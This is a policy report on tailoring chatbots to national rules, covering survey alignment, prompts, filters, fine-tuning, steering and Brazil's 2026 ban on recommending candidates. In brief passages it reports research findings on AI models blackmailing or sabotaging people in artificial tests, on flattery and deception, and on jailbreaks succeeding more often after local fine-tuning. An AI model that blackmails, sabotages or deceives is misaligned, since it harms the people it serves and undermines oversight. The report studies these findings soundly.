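The evidence on language is contradictory. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models 144 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. The models gave a percentage for each possible answer, which the researchers compared with the real percentages in ten countries. The score is 1 for a perfect match and is calculated as 1 − WD/(N − 1), averaged over the questions. N is the number of possible answers, and WD, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much of the model's distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the human one.

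Switching from English to the local language improved the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the models averaged 0.812 when prompted in English with no mention of the country. The average rose to 0.837 when only the language changed, to 0.836 with an English instruction to answer as a Chinese person, and to 0.859 with both. The improvement is consistent but modest relative to the starting score.

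Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found almost no benefit from language. They put 101 questions from the same survey to four models, in 13 combinations of country and language, and had each model choose an answer instead of estimating percentages. They measured how much closer a prompt brought that answer to the country's real responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

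| Change in closeness to real responses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| User says which country they are from | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as a person from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Model predicts how a person from there would answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

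Prediction worked best for three of the four models, and it closed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's original gap. That may partly explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, since estimating percentages is close to predicting how other people will answer. An ordinary chatbot's service may tell it where the user is, but the user wants an answer, not a forecast of public opinion. The second row of the table is therefore the closest to ordinary chatbot use, and the effects there are small.

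Combining a local-language prompt with a country instruction does not reliably help either. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), Luther and Brown compared six models' answers with survey results from China and the United States. Prompting in Chinese reduced the models' total distance from the Chinese results by 15%, and an English instruction to answer as a Chinese person reduced it by 30%. Using both reduced it by only 22%. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the US results than to the Chinese ones under every combination.

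Providers' models may react to the same change in opposite ways. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on personal dilemmas such as an arranged marriage. When the user had named their country, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly more group-minded and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. The shifts were only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and other AI models scored the advice, so the finding needs repeating. Still, a regulator should test each provider's service separately before prescribing one wording for all.

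### How stable the survey results are

Some researchers doubt that a questionnaire measures anything lasting in a model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the options. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. They also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above those in others. The model showed such preferences when it had to choose, but it always picked a neutral option when one was offered.

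Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem. They asked 12 models ten questions about values and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio divides noise by signal. Noise combines how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated with how much they vary when the instructions are reworded. Signal is the spread between the different models' average answers. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 cases. Making the system prompt friendlier or more combative could move a model across a map of world cultures by as much as the distance between some countries.

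The findings on deference norms are mixed. Answers about respect for authority were among the steadier ones, with a median noise-to-signal ratio of 0.42, although noise exceeded signal for a third of the models. Answers about national pride were less stable, with a median ratio of 1.05.

These criticisms do not invalidate all the earlier results. The ratio compares models with one another, so a high value does not prove that naming a country has no effect. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options in their own test, the pattern of scores across countries hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.966). Broad patterns therefore seem more reliable than any single answer or any model's exact position.

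*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey statistics as a test of cultural alignment. A regulator can largely avoid this dispute by testing the behaviour its rule covers. For example, it will learn more about compliance with an election rule from a hundred conversations with the model about an election than from a score for how closely the model matches national values.

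### Whether the instruction holds

A survey question takes one exchange, whereas a voter may talk to a chatbot for an hour and repeatedly ask for something the system prompt forbids. Developers train their models to prioritise the provider's instructions over the user's, but training only makes it likely that they will.

Models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even when there is only one instruction. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations in which models had to keep following instructions drawn from real chats. Accuracy on a single instruction fell by more than 11% as the conversation grew, and by over 40% when models had several instructions to follow. These instructions came from users, and models may follow a system prompt more faithfully. But a provider operating in many countries will already have many of its own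 rules in the system prompt, and each local requirement adds to the number the model must follow.

System prompts are less reliable when users contradict them. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tested system prompt rules against conflicting user requests. With most of the standard methods, compliance with ordinarily worded rules was below 15% when the user made the conflicting request in both of two turns. Firmer wording helped at first, but the improvement did not last when the user repeated the request. *IHDec* (2026) likewise found that an existing method for prioritising system instructions performed worst when the user contradicted them twice.

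Both papers propose a remedy, which is a reason to choose tests on which existing methods struggle. Commercial chatbots also receive much more safety training than many research models. The figures show a weakness, but not how often ChatGPT or Gemini would drop a national election rule. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), another test of conflicting instructions, leaves long conversations to a separate study, partly because testers first have to decide what counts as compliance when instructions change midway. In the German voting study, which is closer to the real case, the models usually named a party when pressed.

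### Restricting search and filtering answers

Many chatbots search the web before answering, and the provider can control which sites they use. The provider could require the electoral authority's pages for questions about polling dates, and exclude sanctioned outlets from all searches. These controls improve answers about facts that change, such as the list of candidates, but have no effect when the model answers from its training data without searching. Lists of banned sites also go out of date, as European internet providers found when RT's material appeared at new addresses.

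An output filter lets the provider catch responses that break local requirements despite the system prompt. The simplest filters look for listed words. More capable ones use a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into categories such as "recommends a candidate".

Checking requests is quick but imprecise, since a question about the candidates' pension plans could lead to a neutral summary or to a recommendation. Checking answers is more precise, but the service must either hold back the text until the check is complete or withdraw words the user has already seen. The filter also needs the rest of the conversation, because an answer such as "I would choose the second one" breaks a ban on recommendations without naming a candidate.

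A separate filter has an advantage over the system prompt because it can apply the same test to every answer, however long the user has argued with the model. It will still miss some violations, especially in languages and dialects for which the provider has few examples.

A filter can wrongly block many legitimate questions even when it looks accurate. Suppose users send a million political questions and 1% of them ask for something the law forbids. A filter that only just met China's two standards for refusals would block 9,500 of the 10,000 forbidden requests and 49,500 of the 990,000 permitted ones, so more than four in five blocked questions would be legitimate. China's test uses difficult questions, and a filter should make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. But even with a tenth as many wrongful blocks, about a third of the blocked questions would be legitimate.

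Refusal rates also vary by subject and language. In tests by Nguyen and Ahmad, a small Llama model refused to answer questions about abortion and homosexuality under all 30 wordings of the instructions, and AceGPT, an Arabic-focused model, refused the question about national pride. Wedgwood and colleagues got usable answers from GPT-5.4 at least 96% of the time, but from Gemini 2.5 Flash only 79% to 86% of the time, depending on the prompt. Gemini refused most often in Arabic, followed by Russian and Hindi. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter.

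### Custom, prohibition and political stance

Prompts are best suited to tone and custom. A provider can tell the model to use formal address, local honorifics or the national calendar, and an occasional lapse does little harm. The survey experiments suggest that the provider should spell out the custom instead of telling the model to behave like a person from the country. "Address older users formally unless they ask you not to" is much less likely to produce stereotypes than "answer as an Iranian would". Filters are of little use here, because blocking an answer over a missing honorific would be worse than the lapse.

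A narrow prohibition, such as a ban on recommending candidates, needs both a system prompt and a filter. The system prompt can tell the model the rule and have it offer something permitted instead, such as a neutral comparison of policies. The filter catches some of the answers that still break the rule. The task is manageable because the list of candidates is short and the election date is known. Together they can probably make violations rare but cannot rule them out. The provider also has to decide how many legitimate questions it will block to prevent one more violation.

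A contested political stance is much harder to impose with system prompts and filters. A system prompt can state the official position on a disputed border, and the model will probably repeat it when asked directly. But the dispute also comes up in questions about history, trade, travel and school maps, where the model has to recognise that the instruction applies. A filter can block an answer that contradicts the government, but it cannot add the praise an official wanted.

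Naming a country in a system prompt does not reliably make a model reflect that country's views on every subject. Wedgwood and colleagues found that country prompts shifted models' answers most on religion and least reliably on democracy and trust in institutions. When predicting people's answers, GPT-5.4 overstated Indians' trust in their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. On democracy and government, Qwen's predictions for the 13 groups were slightly further from people's real answers than its ordinary English responses were. A government that wanted a model to express a particular attitude towards its rule would have to specify that attitude subject by subject, and each added instruction would make the model less likely to follow the others.

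## Localising behaviour by further training

Further training builds a local rule into the model's weights, so the rule does not compete with other instructions in a system prompt. China's testing standard in effect requires such training, and the reported UAE version of ChatGPT would also rely on fine-tuning.

### From a rule to a trained model

The provider starts by having people who know the country turn the rule into example questions and approved answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce those answers, one word or part of a word at a time.

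Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one that local reviewers prefer and one they reject. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before this training. Preference training suits norms that are hard to define, since a reviewer can often recognise a disrespectful answer about a king without being able to say why it is disrespectful. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the ones that comply.

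Training a model only on local rules can weaken its other skills, so developers usually add general-purpose material. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), for example, trained Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1 on Chinese and American safety datasets, with general-purpose examples mixed into both.

The developer does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

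W′ = W + sBA

W is one of the model's large matrices, B and A are two thin matrices, and s is a constant that sets the size of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a typical thickness of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, less than 1% of that. They form an adapter, a small file that the provider can load for users in one country and leave out for everyone else.

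The developer then tests the new version on questions outside the training set, in every language the service offers. It also has to repeat its usual tests of general ability and safety.

### Steering a model while it runs

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its weights. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues developed a way to do this for 22 countries in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026). They ran 4,334 statements about the countries' customs, food and institutions through each model. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of simpler features, to find which features responded. For example, one feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B responded to olives and olive oil, and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

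The researchers kept the features that gave the most information about which country a statement described, and averaged them into a profile for each country. Subtracting the average profile of the other 21 countries left what was distinctive about the target. They converted this difference back into the model's own internal numbers, as a vector v, and added it at every layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activity at that layer and α is the steering strength. Too much steering makes the text incoherent, so the team discarded settings that had this effect.

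A test on creative writing compared a steered model, whose prompt named no country, with an unsteered model whose prompt included a line such as "I am from Thailand". Two AI judges decided which text was truer to the culture. With Gemma-2-9B, steering won 48% of the comparisons, lost 24% and tied the rest. Combining steering with the country prompt won 55% against the prompt alone. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand, but for Egypt it won only five and lost 11 unless the prompt also named the country.

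The comparison is somewhat generous to steering. For each country, the team chose the smallest strength at which steering scored higher than the prompt, while the prompt was a single fixed line that nobody had tried to improve. Putting a less obvious Thai dish in a story is also very different from complying with a law. It is hard to see how a vector that makes text more Brazilian could encode a ban on recommending candidates.

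Steering can also change values other than the one targeted. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) shifted three open models towards four cultures along the two axes that the World Values Survey uses to map societies, traditional to secular values and survival to self-expression. Shifting a model along one axis also shifted it along the other, as the two correlate among people. Prompts had the same effect. A government that made a model more respectful of authority might therefore also change its answers about personal freedom.

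Steering requires access to the model itself, so a bank that sends questions to an American company's model over the internet cannot steer it. Only the provider can do so, or whoever runs a copy if the model is open-weight.

### How much training gains over a prompt

Two experiments with World Values Survey data show what fine-tuning adds when the prompt already describes the person the model is imitating. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, described real respondents from 12 countries in about 60 words each and had models predict their answers, training them on 15 survey questions and testing them on six others. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, gave models only a person's country, sex, age group and education. They trained each model on the five groups it had imitated worst, using questions unrelated to religion, then tested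 it on a question about how important God is in a person's life.

| Model and study | Training examples | Measure | Prompt only | Prompt and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, Ziaei | 100,000 | Correct predictions | 49.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Ziaei | 100,000 | Correct predictions | 38.4% | 53.0% |
| Bielik-11B, Czolgowski and Iyasele | 1,180 | Distance from real answers (0 is a perfect match) | 0.342 | 0.284 |
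| Qwen3-4B, Czolgowski and Iyasele | 1,003 | Distance from real answers (0 is a perfect match) | 0.578 | 0.659 |

Three of the four models improved on questions they had not trained on, so they had learned more than a list of answers. But the smaller Qwen model needed 100,000 examples just to match the 52.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to each of Ziaei's questions. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* also notes that models fine-tuned on surveys do less well on new questions than on familiar ones.

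Bielik, a Polish model, improved by 16.8% on its five American target groups after less than 14 minutes of training on one processor. The same training method made Alibaba's Qwen3-4B worse for four of its five Chinese groups. Qwen3-4B is smaller than Bielik, and its answers were further from the real ones before training. Either difference might explain the failure. Neither result is strong evidence, because the test used only one question and five groups per model.

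Local customs are closer than survey answers to what a government might want to require. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 everyday situations from descriptions of 75 countries. In one, a guest at an Indonesian birthday party gives the host a present, which the host should put aside to open later. When the prompt named only the country, three open models gave advice that matched the local norm 58% to 75% of the time. Fine-tuning added 4.5 to 11.8 percentage points. Stating the norm in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised the match rate to between 93% and 96%.

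If a government can state its rule in a sentence, the provider should put that sentence in the prompt before considering training. Training helped much more when the prompt contained a false claim. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real norm, the models gave the right advice only 16% to 43% of the time. After fine-tuning on examples that included such false claims, they gave it 85% to 93% of the time, even for countries missing from the training set. The fine-tuning slightly reduced their accuracy when the stated norm was true.

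The gain probably carried over to new countries because the models already had the knowledge. When Arif and colleagues stopped Meta's Llama from drawing on the false statement while it answered, its share of correct answers rose from 18% to 58%, almost exactly its score when the prompt named only the country. Training seems to have taught the models to rely on earlier learning rather than on claims in the prompt.

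This matters for a service that has to apply local rules, because users can make false claims too. A voter might tell a chatbot that recommending candidates is legal in Brazil. The provider's rule also reaches the model as a statement in the text, so a model trained to distrust such statements might ignore the provider's notice that a law had changed since its training. The provider would have to train the model to believe the system prompt and doubt the user, which the experiment did not test.

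There is little evidence on the effect of language. Ziaei used only English prompts, even for people surveyed in other languages. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which English examples of Japanese moral norms worked better than Japanese examples of Western ones. The content of the examples may therefore matter more than their language, but a regulator in a country with several languages would still want results for each one.

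### What else the training changes

The training that improved Bielik's answers for Americans moved its answers for Chinese groups 50.2% further from the real ones, because it raised the model's estimate of religious belief almost everywhere. Answers for Slovaks, whose religiosity is close to the American level, improved by 10.4%. The average change across all the groups outside the training set was too small to be statistically significant, so a test that reported only the average would not have shown the larger error for Chinese groups. Answers for the other American groups got slightly worse on average, so the training did not make the model dependable even for Americans.

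A provider can limit this kind of harm by using the adapter only in the country it was made for, but users there will still ask about other countries and may get worse answers.

Survey training can also make a model's answers even more uniform than prompts alone do. Ziaei measured how much of the real spread of opinion each model reproduced. The fine-tuned Tulu model, the most accurate in the study, reproduced half of it overall, with 87% for Britain and only 11% for Nigeria. Making its output more random did not help. Survey training caused only part of the loss, because the general training that turns a raw model into an assistant had already removed about half the spread.

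When asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. The average Kenyan answer was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never. Few people would want a chatbot's advice to reflect that range of views, but reducing varied views to a single answer would do more harm on questions about government.

Further training need not reduce a model's general ability. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment that trained a model on principles collected from the public. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.1% of the original. Safety may be easier to damage. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested models with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards and concluded that fine-tuning for local relevance can make such attacks more likely to succeed. Domestically developed models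 seemed more vulnerable than those of the leading companies, but the two groups differ in much more than their local training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

Developers often save money by having an existing model write the training examples, but the model being trained can pick up that model's habits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated why a version of Google's Gemini became confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. Both behaviours came largely from the model that had written its training answers, and they often persisted after the visibly bad examples were removed. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers worked when deleting the questions did not. A government that has an American or Chinese model write its national examples could import some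 of that model's behaviour without noticing.

### How far a trained rule carries

A provider cannot train on every question that users will ask, so a country version has to apply its rule to cases outside its training examples. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and concerns ethical behaviour rather than local law. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from blackmailing or sabotaging people in fictional dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar dilemmas, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

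When the examples also explained why the good choice was right, the rate fell to about 3%. A different set of examples, in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas, needed only three million tokens (words or parts of words) to match what the test-like examples had achieved with about 85 million. The model trained on them also behaved better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can hide a fault without fixing it.

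This is another reason to be wary of tests that developers can prepare for, such as China's. A regulator would learn more from questions developers haven't seen and from tasks unlike those in the training set. Anthropic found that safety training made up almost entirely of ordinary chats had not prepared Claude for work with software tools. Similarly, a chatbot that learned neutrality from voters' questions might not stay neutral when asked to draft a leaflet or sort the day's political news.

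The same examples can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned both identically. The models ended up with different values. A regulator that gave OpenAI and Google the same national dataset could therefore get different results.

Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that the company's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings.

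If reasons help a model apply a rule to new cases, some national requirements should be easier to teach than others. A provider can explain that a chatbot should leave the choice of candidate to the voter, and a model can apply that idea to a leaflet or a quiz. A list of embarrassing topics to avoid about a royal family has no comparable principle behind it, so the model would have to learn it case by case.

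### The cost of many versions

A provider with versions for 30 countries that updates its model four times a year has to run 120 local evaluations a year, even with only one set of tests per version. If each evaluation used the smallest samples that China's standard allows, 1,600 answers in total, the provider would have 192,000 answers to grade each year. At a minute each, that would take 3,200 hours, or less than two years of full-time work for one person. A large company could supply those hours, but it would have more trouble finding reviewers who know the law, politics and languages of 30 countries and keeping them available for every update.

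Further training is coming to need little computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt involved about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The best methods largely preserved general ability and outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. The agents could work this way because public tests for these behaviours already existed, but someone would first have to write tests for most national rules.

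The number of evaluations also depends on where the provider puts the rules. The provider can make a separate version for each country, train one model on all 30 sets of rules, or keep one model and switch local prompts and filters on and off. The table assumes that each year the provider updates the model four times and each country changes one rule, which the provider handles separately.

| Design | Local tests after model updates | General ability and safety tests after model updates | Local tests after rule changes |
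|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights or adapter for each country | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| One model trained on every country's rules | 120 | 4 | 900 |
| One model with switchable prompts and filters | 120 | 4 | 30 |

Switchable rules still require the 120 local tests, because any update to the shared model can change how it follows each country's instructions. But the provider does not have to check 30 different models for general faults. Training every rule into one model looks like the worst option, since each change could disturb the model's behaviour in the other 29 countries, as Bielik's American training disturbed its Chinese answers. The provider could avoid most of the 900 tests by holding rule changes until the next model update, but a country might then wait three months for the model to follow a new law.

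A single set of weights must also handle contradictory requirements. India and Pakistan have different official maps of Kashmir, so a model trained on both would need training examples that name the country whose rule applies. The service would again depend on locating the user correctly. Training a separate version for each country avoids the conflict but leaves more models to maintain.

Adapters are a compromise. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, which attached 11 adapters to a single Llama model and let users choose between them. Each adapter was trained to reflect a different group's outlook. A provider could instead choose the adapter by country. A provider could also train a separate checker for each country's law. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to reason about whether a situation complied with the EU's AI Act and data protection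 law. When the law changed, the provider could replace the checker without changing the main model, but the provider would still need a set of worked cases for each country.

### Content, elections and deference

Outside China, a provider rarely needs a national version of its model to deal with harmful content. It can train the shared model once to refuse what most countries prohibit, and use filters to handle local differences.

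Election rules change too often to train into a national version of a model. Candidates withdraw, courts reinterpret the law, and the rule may lapse after polling day. But a provider could train its shared model to stay neutral whenever the system prompt requires it, however hard the user pushes, and supply the dates and candidates for each election in the prompt. This would address the main weakness of prompts, which is that models tend to stop following them under pressure. The results of Arif and colleagues suggest that such resistance can be taught, but they tested it on customs and with a single false claim, not against prolonged argument from a voter.

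Training has the greatest advantage over prompting when the requirement is a norm of deference. Reviewers can mark thousands of answers as respectful or disrespectful, and a model can learn a tone from them that no list of instructions would capture. The risks are also greatest here, because a learned attitude can spread to subjects nobody intended and play down disagreements that exist in the country. Training is also harder to detect than a prompt. If a provider publishes its system prompt, readers can see an instruction to praise the king. Fine-tuned weights contain no such sentence, so an outsider would have to put the same questions to the local version and the one sold elsewhere, and look for what was missing.

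## Brazil's 2026 ban on chatbots recommending candidates

Brazil's highest electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), runs national elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges disputes about them. In March 2026, seven months before the presidential election, it issued Resolution 23.755, which bans AI companies from steering voters, including through chatbots that recommend candidates. The ban is probably the best test so far of whether a country can change what foreign chatbots tell its citizens, because the best-known chatbots in Brazil are all foreign and anyone with a phone can check their answers.

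ITS Rio's May report reproduces the operative text. The first clause forbids providers to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates or parties. The second forbids them to give opinions, indicate a preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone "directly or indirectly". Both clauses apply even when the user asks.

The ban therefore applies when a voter sets out their own priorities and asks which candidate shares them. Gemini's results with German voters suggest that such advice can be useful, but Brazil gave up that benefit to keep biased advice away from voters. The word "disfavour" could extend the ban to accurate statements that hurt a candidate. In May, Claude told ITS Rio's testers that former president Jair Bolsonaro could not stand until 2030 because of a conviction by the TSE. Voters need to know this, but it could hurt his cause. A sensible court would not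 punish such an answer, but neither clause makes an exception for accurate statements.

The clauses do not define ranking, set a tolerated error rate or explain how to measure compliance. ITS Rio's first study, *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026), found the four verbs in the first clause unclear.

### Ordinance 463

On 30 July, the TSE (2026) supplied some of the missing procedure by publishing Ordinance 463. It required large internet companies to file a compliance plan explaining how they meet each obligation by 16 August, 17 days later.

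The duty to file a plan applies to groups with more than five million monthly users in Brazil across all their services, so Meta and Google cannot avoid it by counting only their chatbots' users. The court can also ask a smaller but influential company for a simplified plan. Companies that do not have to file a plan must still obey the ban.

The ordinance lets each company choose its own technical methods but requires evidence that they work. A company's own assurances, general commitments and abstract descriptions of internal policy are not enough. Each measure needs a deadline, an expected result and a plan for reaching it. The court can also order a technical audit.

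Article 15, which covers AI, requires safeguards against opinions, content that favours a candidate, and voting recommendations. It omits the word "rank" but cites the clause that contains it. Companies must also describe how often they test the safeguards before and during the election period, and how they stop users from getting round them.

A plan has a public part and a confidential part that only the court sees. Companies must disclose publicly that each measure exists, what it does, which duty it serves and, through an aggregate figure, how well it is working.

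The ordinance allows a foreign provider to withhold information even from the court if it can show that disclosure would reveal a trade secret, break another country's law, or be technically impossible. The court's president decides whether the reason is good enough. If it is not, the court publicly records a partial failure to comply.

A company that files no plan faces mild consequences. The court gives it five working days to correct the omission. Meanwhile, the court lists the company publicly as a defaulter, may demand the missing information directly, and withholds the accreditation and registration connected with paid political promotion. OpenAI does not accept political advertising, so losing that status would not affect it. The ordinance sets no fine of its own, but parties, candidates and others with standing under the election law can still go to court. Companies had other reasons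 to cooperate, since Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked the social network X in 2024.

*Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed plans describing labels for AI-generated content and ways of avoiding vote recommendations. The ordinance also covers social networks, messaging services and search engines, so some of the plans may not be for chatbots.

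### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI filed its plan on the last day allowed. To comply with Article 15, it relies on several layers of safeguards that it uses worldwide, and it states that it has no single filter for elections. The first layer is the Model Spec's default of objectivity, which includes not promoting or opposing political positions. The others are usage policies, trained refusals, automatic classifiers, user reports and human reviewers.

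Many of these safeguards address a different problem from the one ITS Rio tested. OpenAI bans campaigns from using ChatGPT to mass-produce messages, run public chatbots or invent endorsements. In its example of a refusal, a user asks for messages urging a particular group of voters to support a candidate. A person who privately asks whom to vote for is not running a campaign, and the public text gives no example of how ChatGPT should reply. OpenAI promises only "adequate treatment" of requests to rank candidates, which could mean a refusal, a neutral list or a summary of the polls.

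Little in the public version is specific to Brazil. OpenAI promised live vote counts from the Associated Press on election night, as in the United States. It added that the campaign work it normally allows, such as drafting speeches, must not break Brazilian election law. The court can send OpenAI orders through Kodex, a portal for government requests, but must first open an account there. OpenAI also set up an early-warning system for the 2026 election cycle, which looks for signs such as forged election documents and the impersonation of candidates. The public text does not mention a system prompt for Brazil, a list of Brazilian candidates or a test in Portuguese, though any of these could be in the passages OpenAI blacked out.

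The testing section describes a worldwide check for political bias, in which another AI model grades the answers to about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some of them emotionally charged. It checks for five faults, including expressing a personal political view, covering one side more fully than the other and refusing a political question without good reason. But ChatGPT could pass this check and still break the Brazilian rule, as ITS Rio reads it, by listing the candidates in the order of the latest poll and describing each of them fairly. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should also not avoid a subject merely because it is politically sensitive, so the company's general policy discourages refusing to answer, which is the simplest way of complying.

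In October 2025, before the Brazilian ban existed, OpenAI reported that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's sampled answers showed signs of political bias. That result was for GPT-5 models, whereas the plan elsewhere describes the safety testing of GPT-5.6. The percentage also covers answers on every subject. If 1% of the answers were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean bias in 1% of the political ones.

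The table compares several of the ordinance's demands with the public version of the plan.

| What the ordinance asks for | What OpenAI's public plan contains |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against favouring candidates or recommending a vote | Several worldwide safeguards, with no separate election filter |
| How often the company tests them before and during the election period | Tests before each new model and "continuous" tests afterwards, without dates or intervals |
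| A public figure showing how well each measure works | The column for monitoring and evidence is blacked out for every AI measure |
| No measure kept wholly confidential | Two rows of the table of AI measures are blacked out completely |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the ordinance, which was meant to let voters and outside researchers see at least the overall results. The court can judge whether the evidence is good because it has the full text, but the public cannot. One of the hidden measures may be the control on intimate images that OpenAI mentions elsewhere in the plan, in which case the public at least knows it exists.

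OpenAI's exclusions cover products that other companies build on its models. It also said that third parties are responsible for material from outside apps that appears inside ChatGPT, which could include a ranking of candidates. A voter who sees such a ranking in ChatGPT will probably not know that OpenAI considers a third party responsible for it.

### What the tests found from March to July

ITS Rio's researchers tested the seven chatbots repeatedly during 2026, starting a new conversation for each question. They asked who the candidates were, whom to vote for, and who would be best on crime, health or the economy. They also asked about the best candidate for governor in five states. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per chatbot, matching the 11 questions about candidates on the list.

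The institute's fourth round, on 2–6 July, covered the governor's race in all 27 states, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026). The percentages are consistent with 33 answers per chatbot, 27 about governors and six about the presidency.

The table shows the share of answers that ITS Rio counted as ranking or prioritising candidates, with 95% intervals in brackets calculated from the inferred numbers of answers. The published 17% for Claude in March is consistent with two answers out of 12, but with no whole number of answers out of 11.

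| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% (0–26) | 100% (74–100) | 97% (85–99) |
| ChatGPT | 82% (52–95) | 91% (62–98) | 94% (80–98) |
| Gemini | 91% (62–98) | 91% (62–98) | 82% (66–91) |
| Perplexity | 100% (74–100) | 91% (62–98) | 76% (59–87) |
| Grok | 100% (74–100) | 82% (52–95) | 100% (90–100) |
| Claude | 17% (5–45) | 55% (28–79) | 100% (90–100) |
| DeepSeek | 73% (43–90) | 36% (15–65) | 85% (69–93) |
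| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation when samples are small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of answers with a ranking, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. ChatGPT's rise from 9 to 10 answers out of 11 between March and May could easily be chance, as could most changes in the table. Meta AI's jump after March is far too large to be chance, and the later rises for Claude and DeepSeek probably are too.

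On average, chatbots broke the rule more often in May than in March, but the increase came entirely from Meta AI. Across the other six services, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. There is little sign that the ban improved these services' compliance and no sign that it reduced it.

The July average is also higher partly because the questions changed. Chatbots ranked candidates in 93% of answers about governors and 81% of those about the presidency, and governors made up a much larger share of the questions in July than in May. Giving the two groups the same weight as in May lowers the July average to about 86%. The remaining rise of eight percentage points has a 95% interval from about −3 to +20, so it too could be due to chance. Either way, ranking, as ITS Rio defines it, was still very common four months after the ban.

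All these tests took place before the compliance plans existed, so they cannot show whether the plans worked. The evidence from August is less detailed. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026), published on 21 August, reported a study by the campaign group Ekő, which found that chatbots made mistakes about the election, tailored their answers to the user and sometimes suggested candidates. The newspaper, Correio Braziliense, ran its own test and found that the platforms behaved differently.

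ITS Rio's project website, *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?*, offers researchers a daily archive of answers about the presidential and state races. The archive could show whether answers changed after 16 August. But ITS Rio collects the answers through the companies' APIs, the connections that outside developers use, which may lack the public app's instructions and filters. A company could reasonably object that the archive shows how its model behaves through the API, not in the app voters use. For a legal case, someone would still have to repeat the test in the app.

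### What counts as ranking

Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* reported that the main AI tools in Brazil still broke the court's rule in pre-election tests. Whether they broke it depends largely on the definition of ranking.

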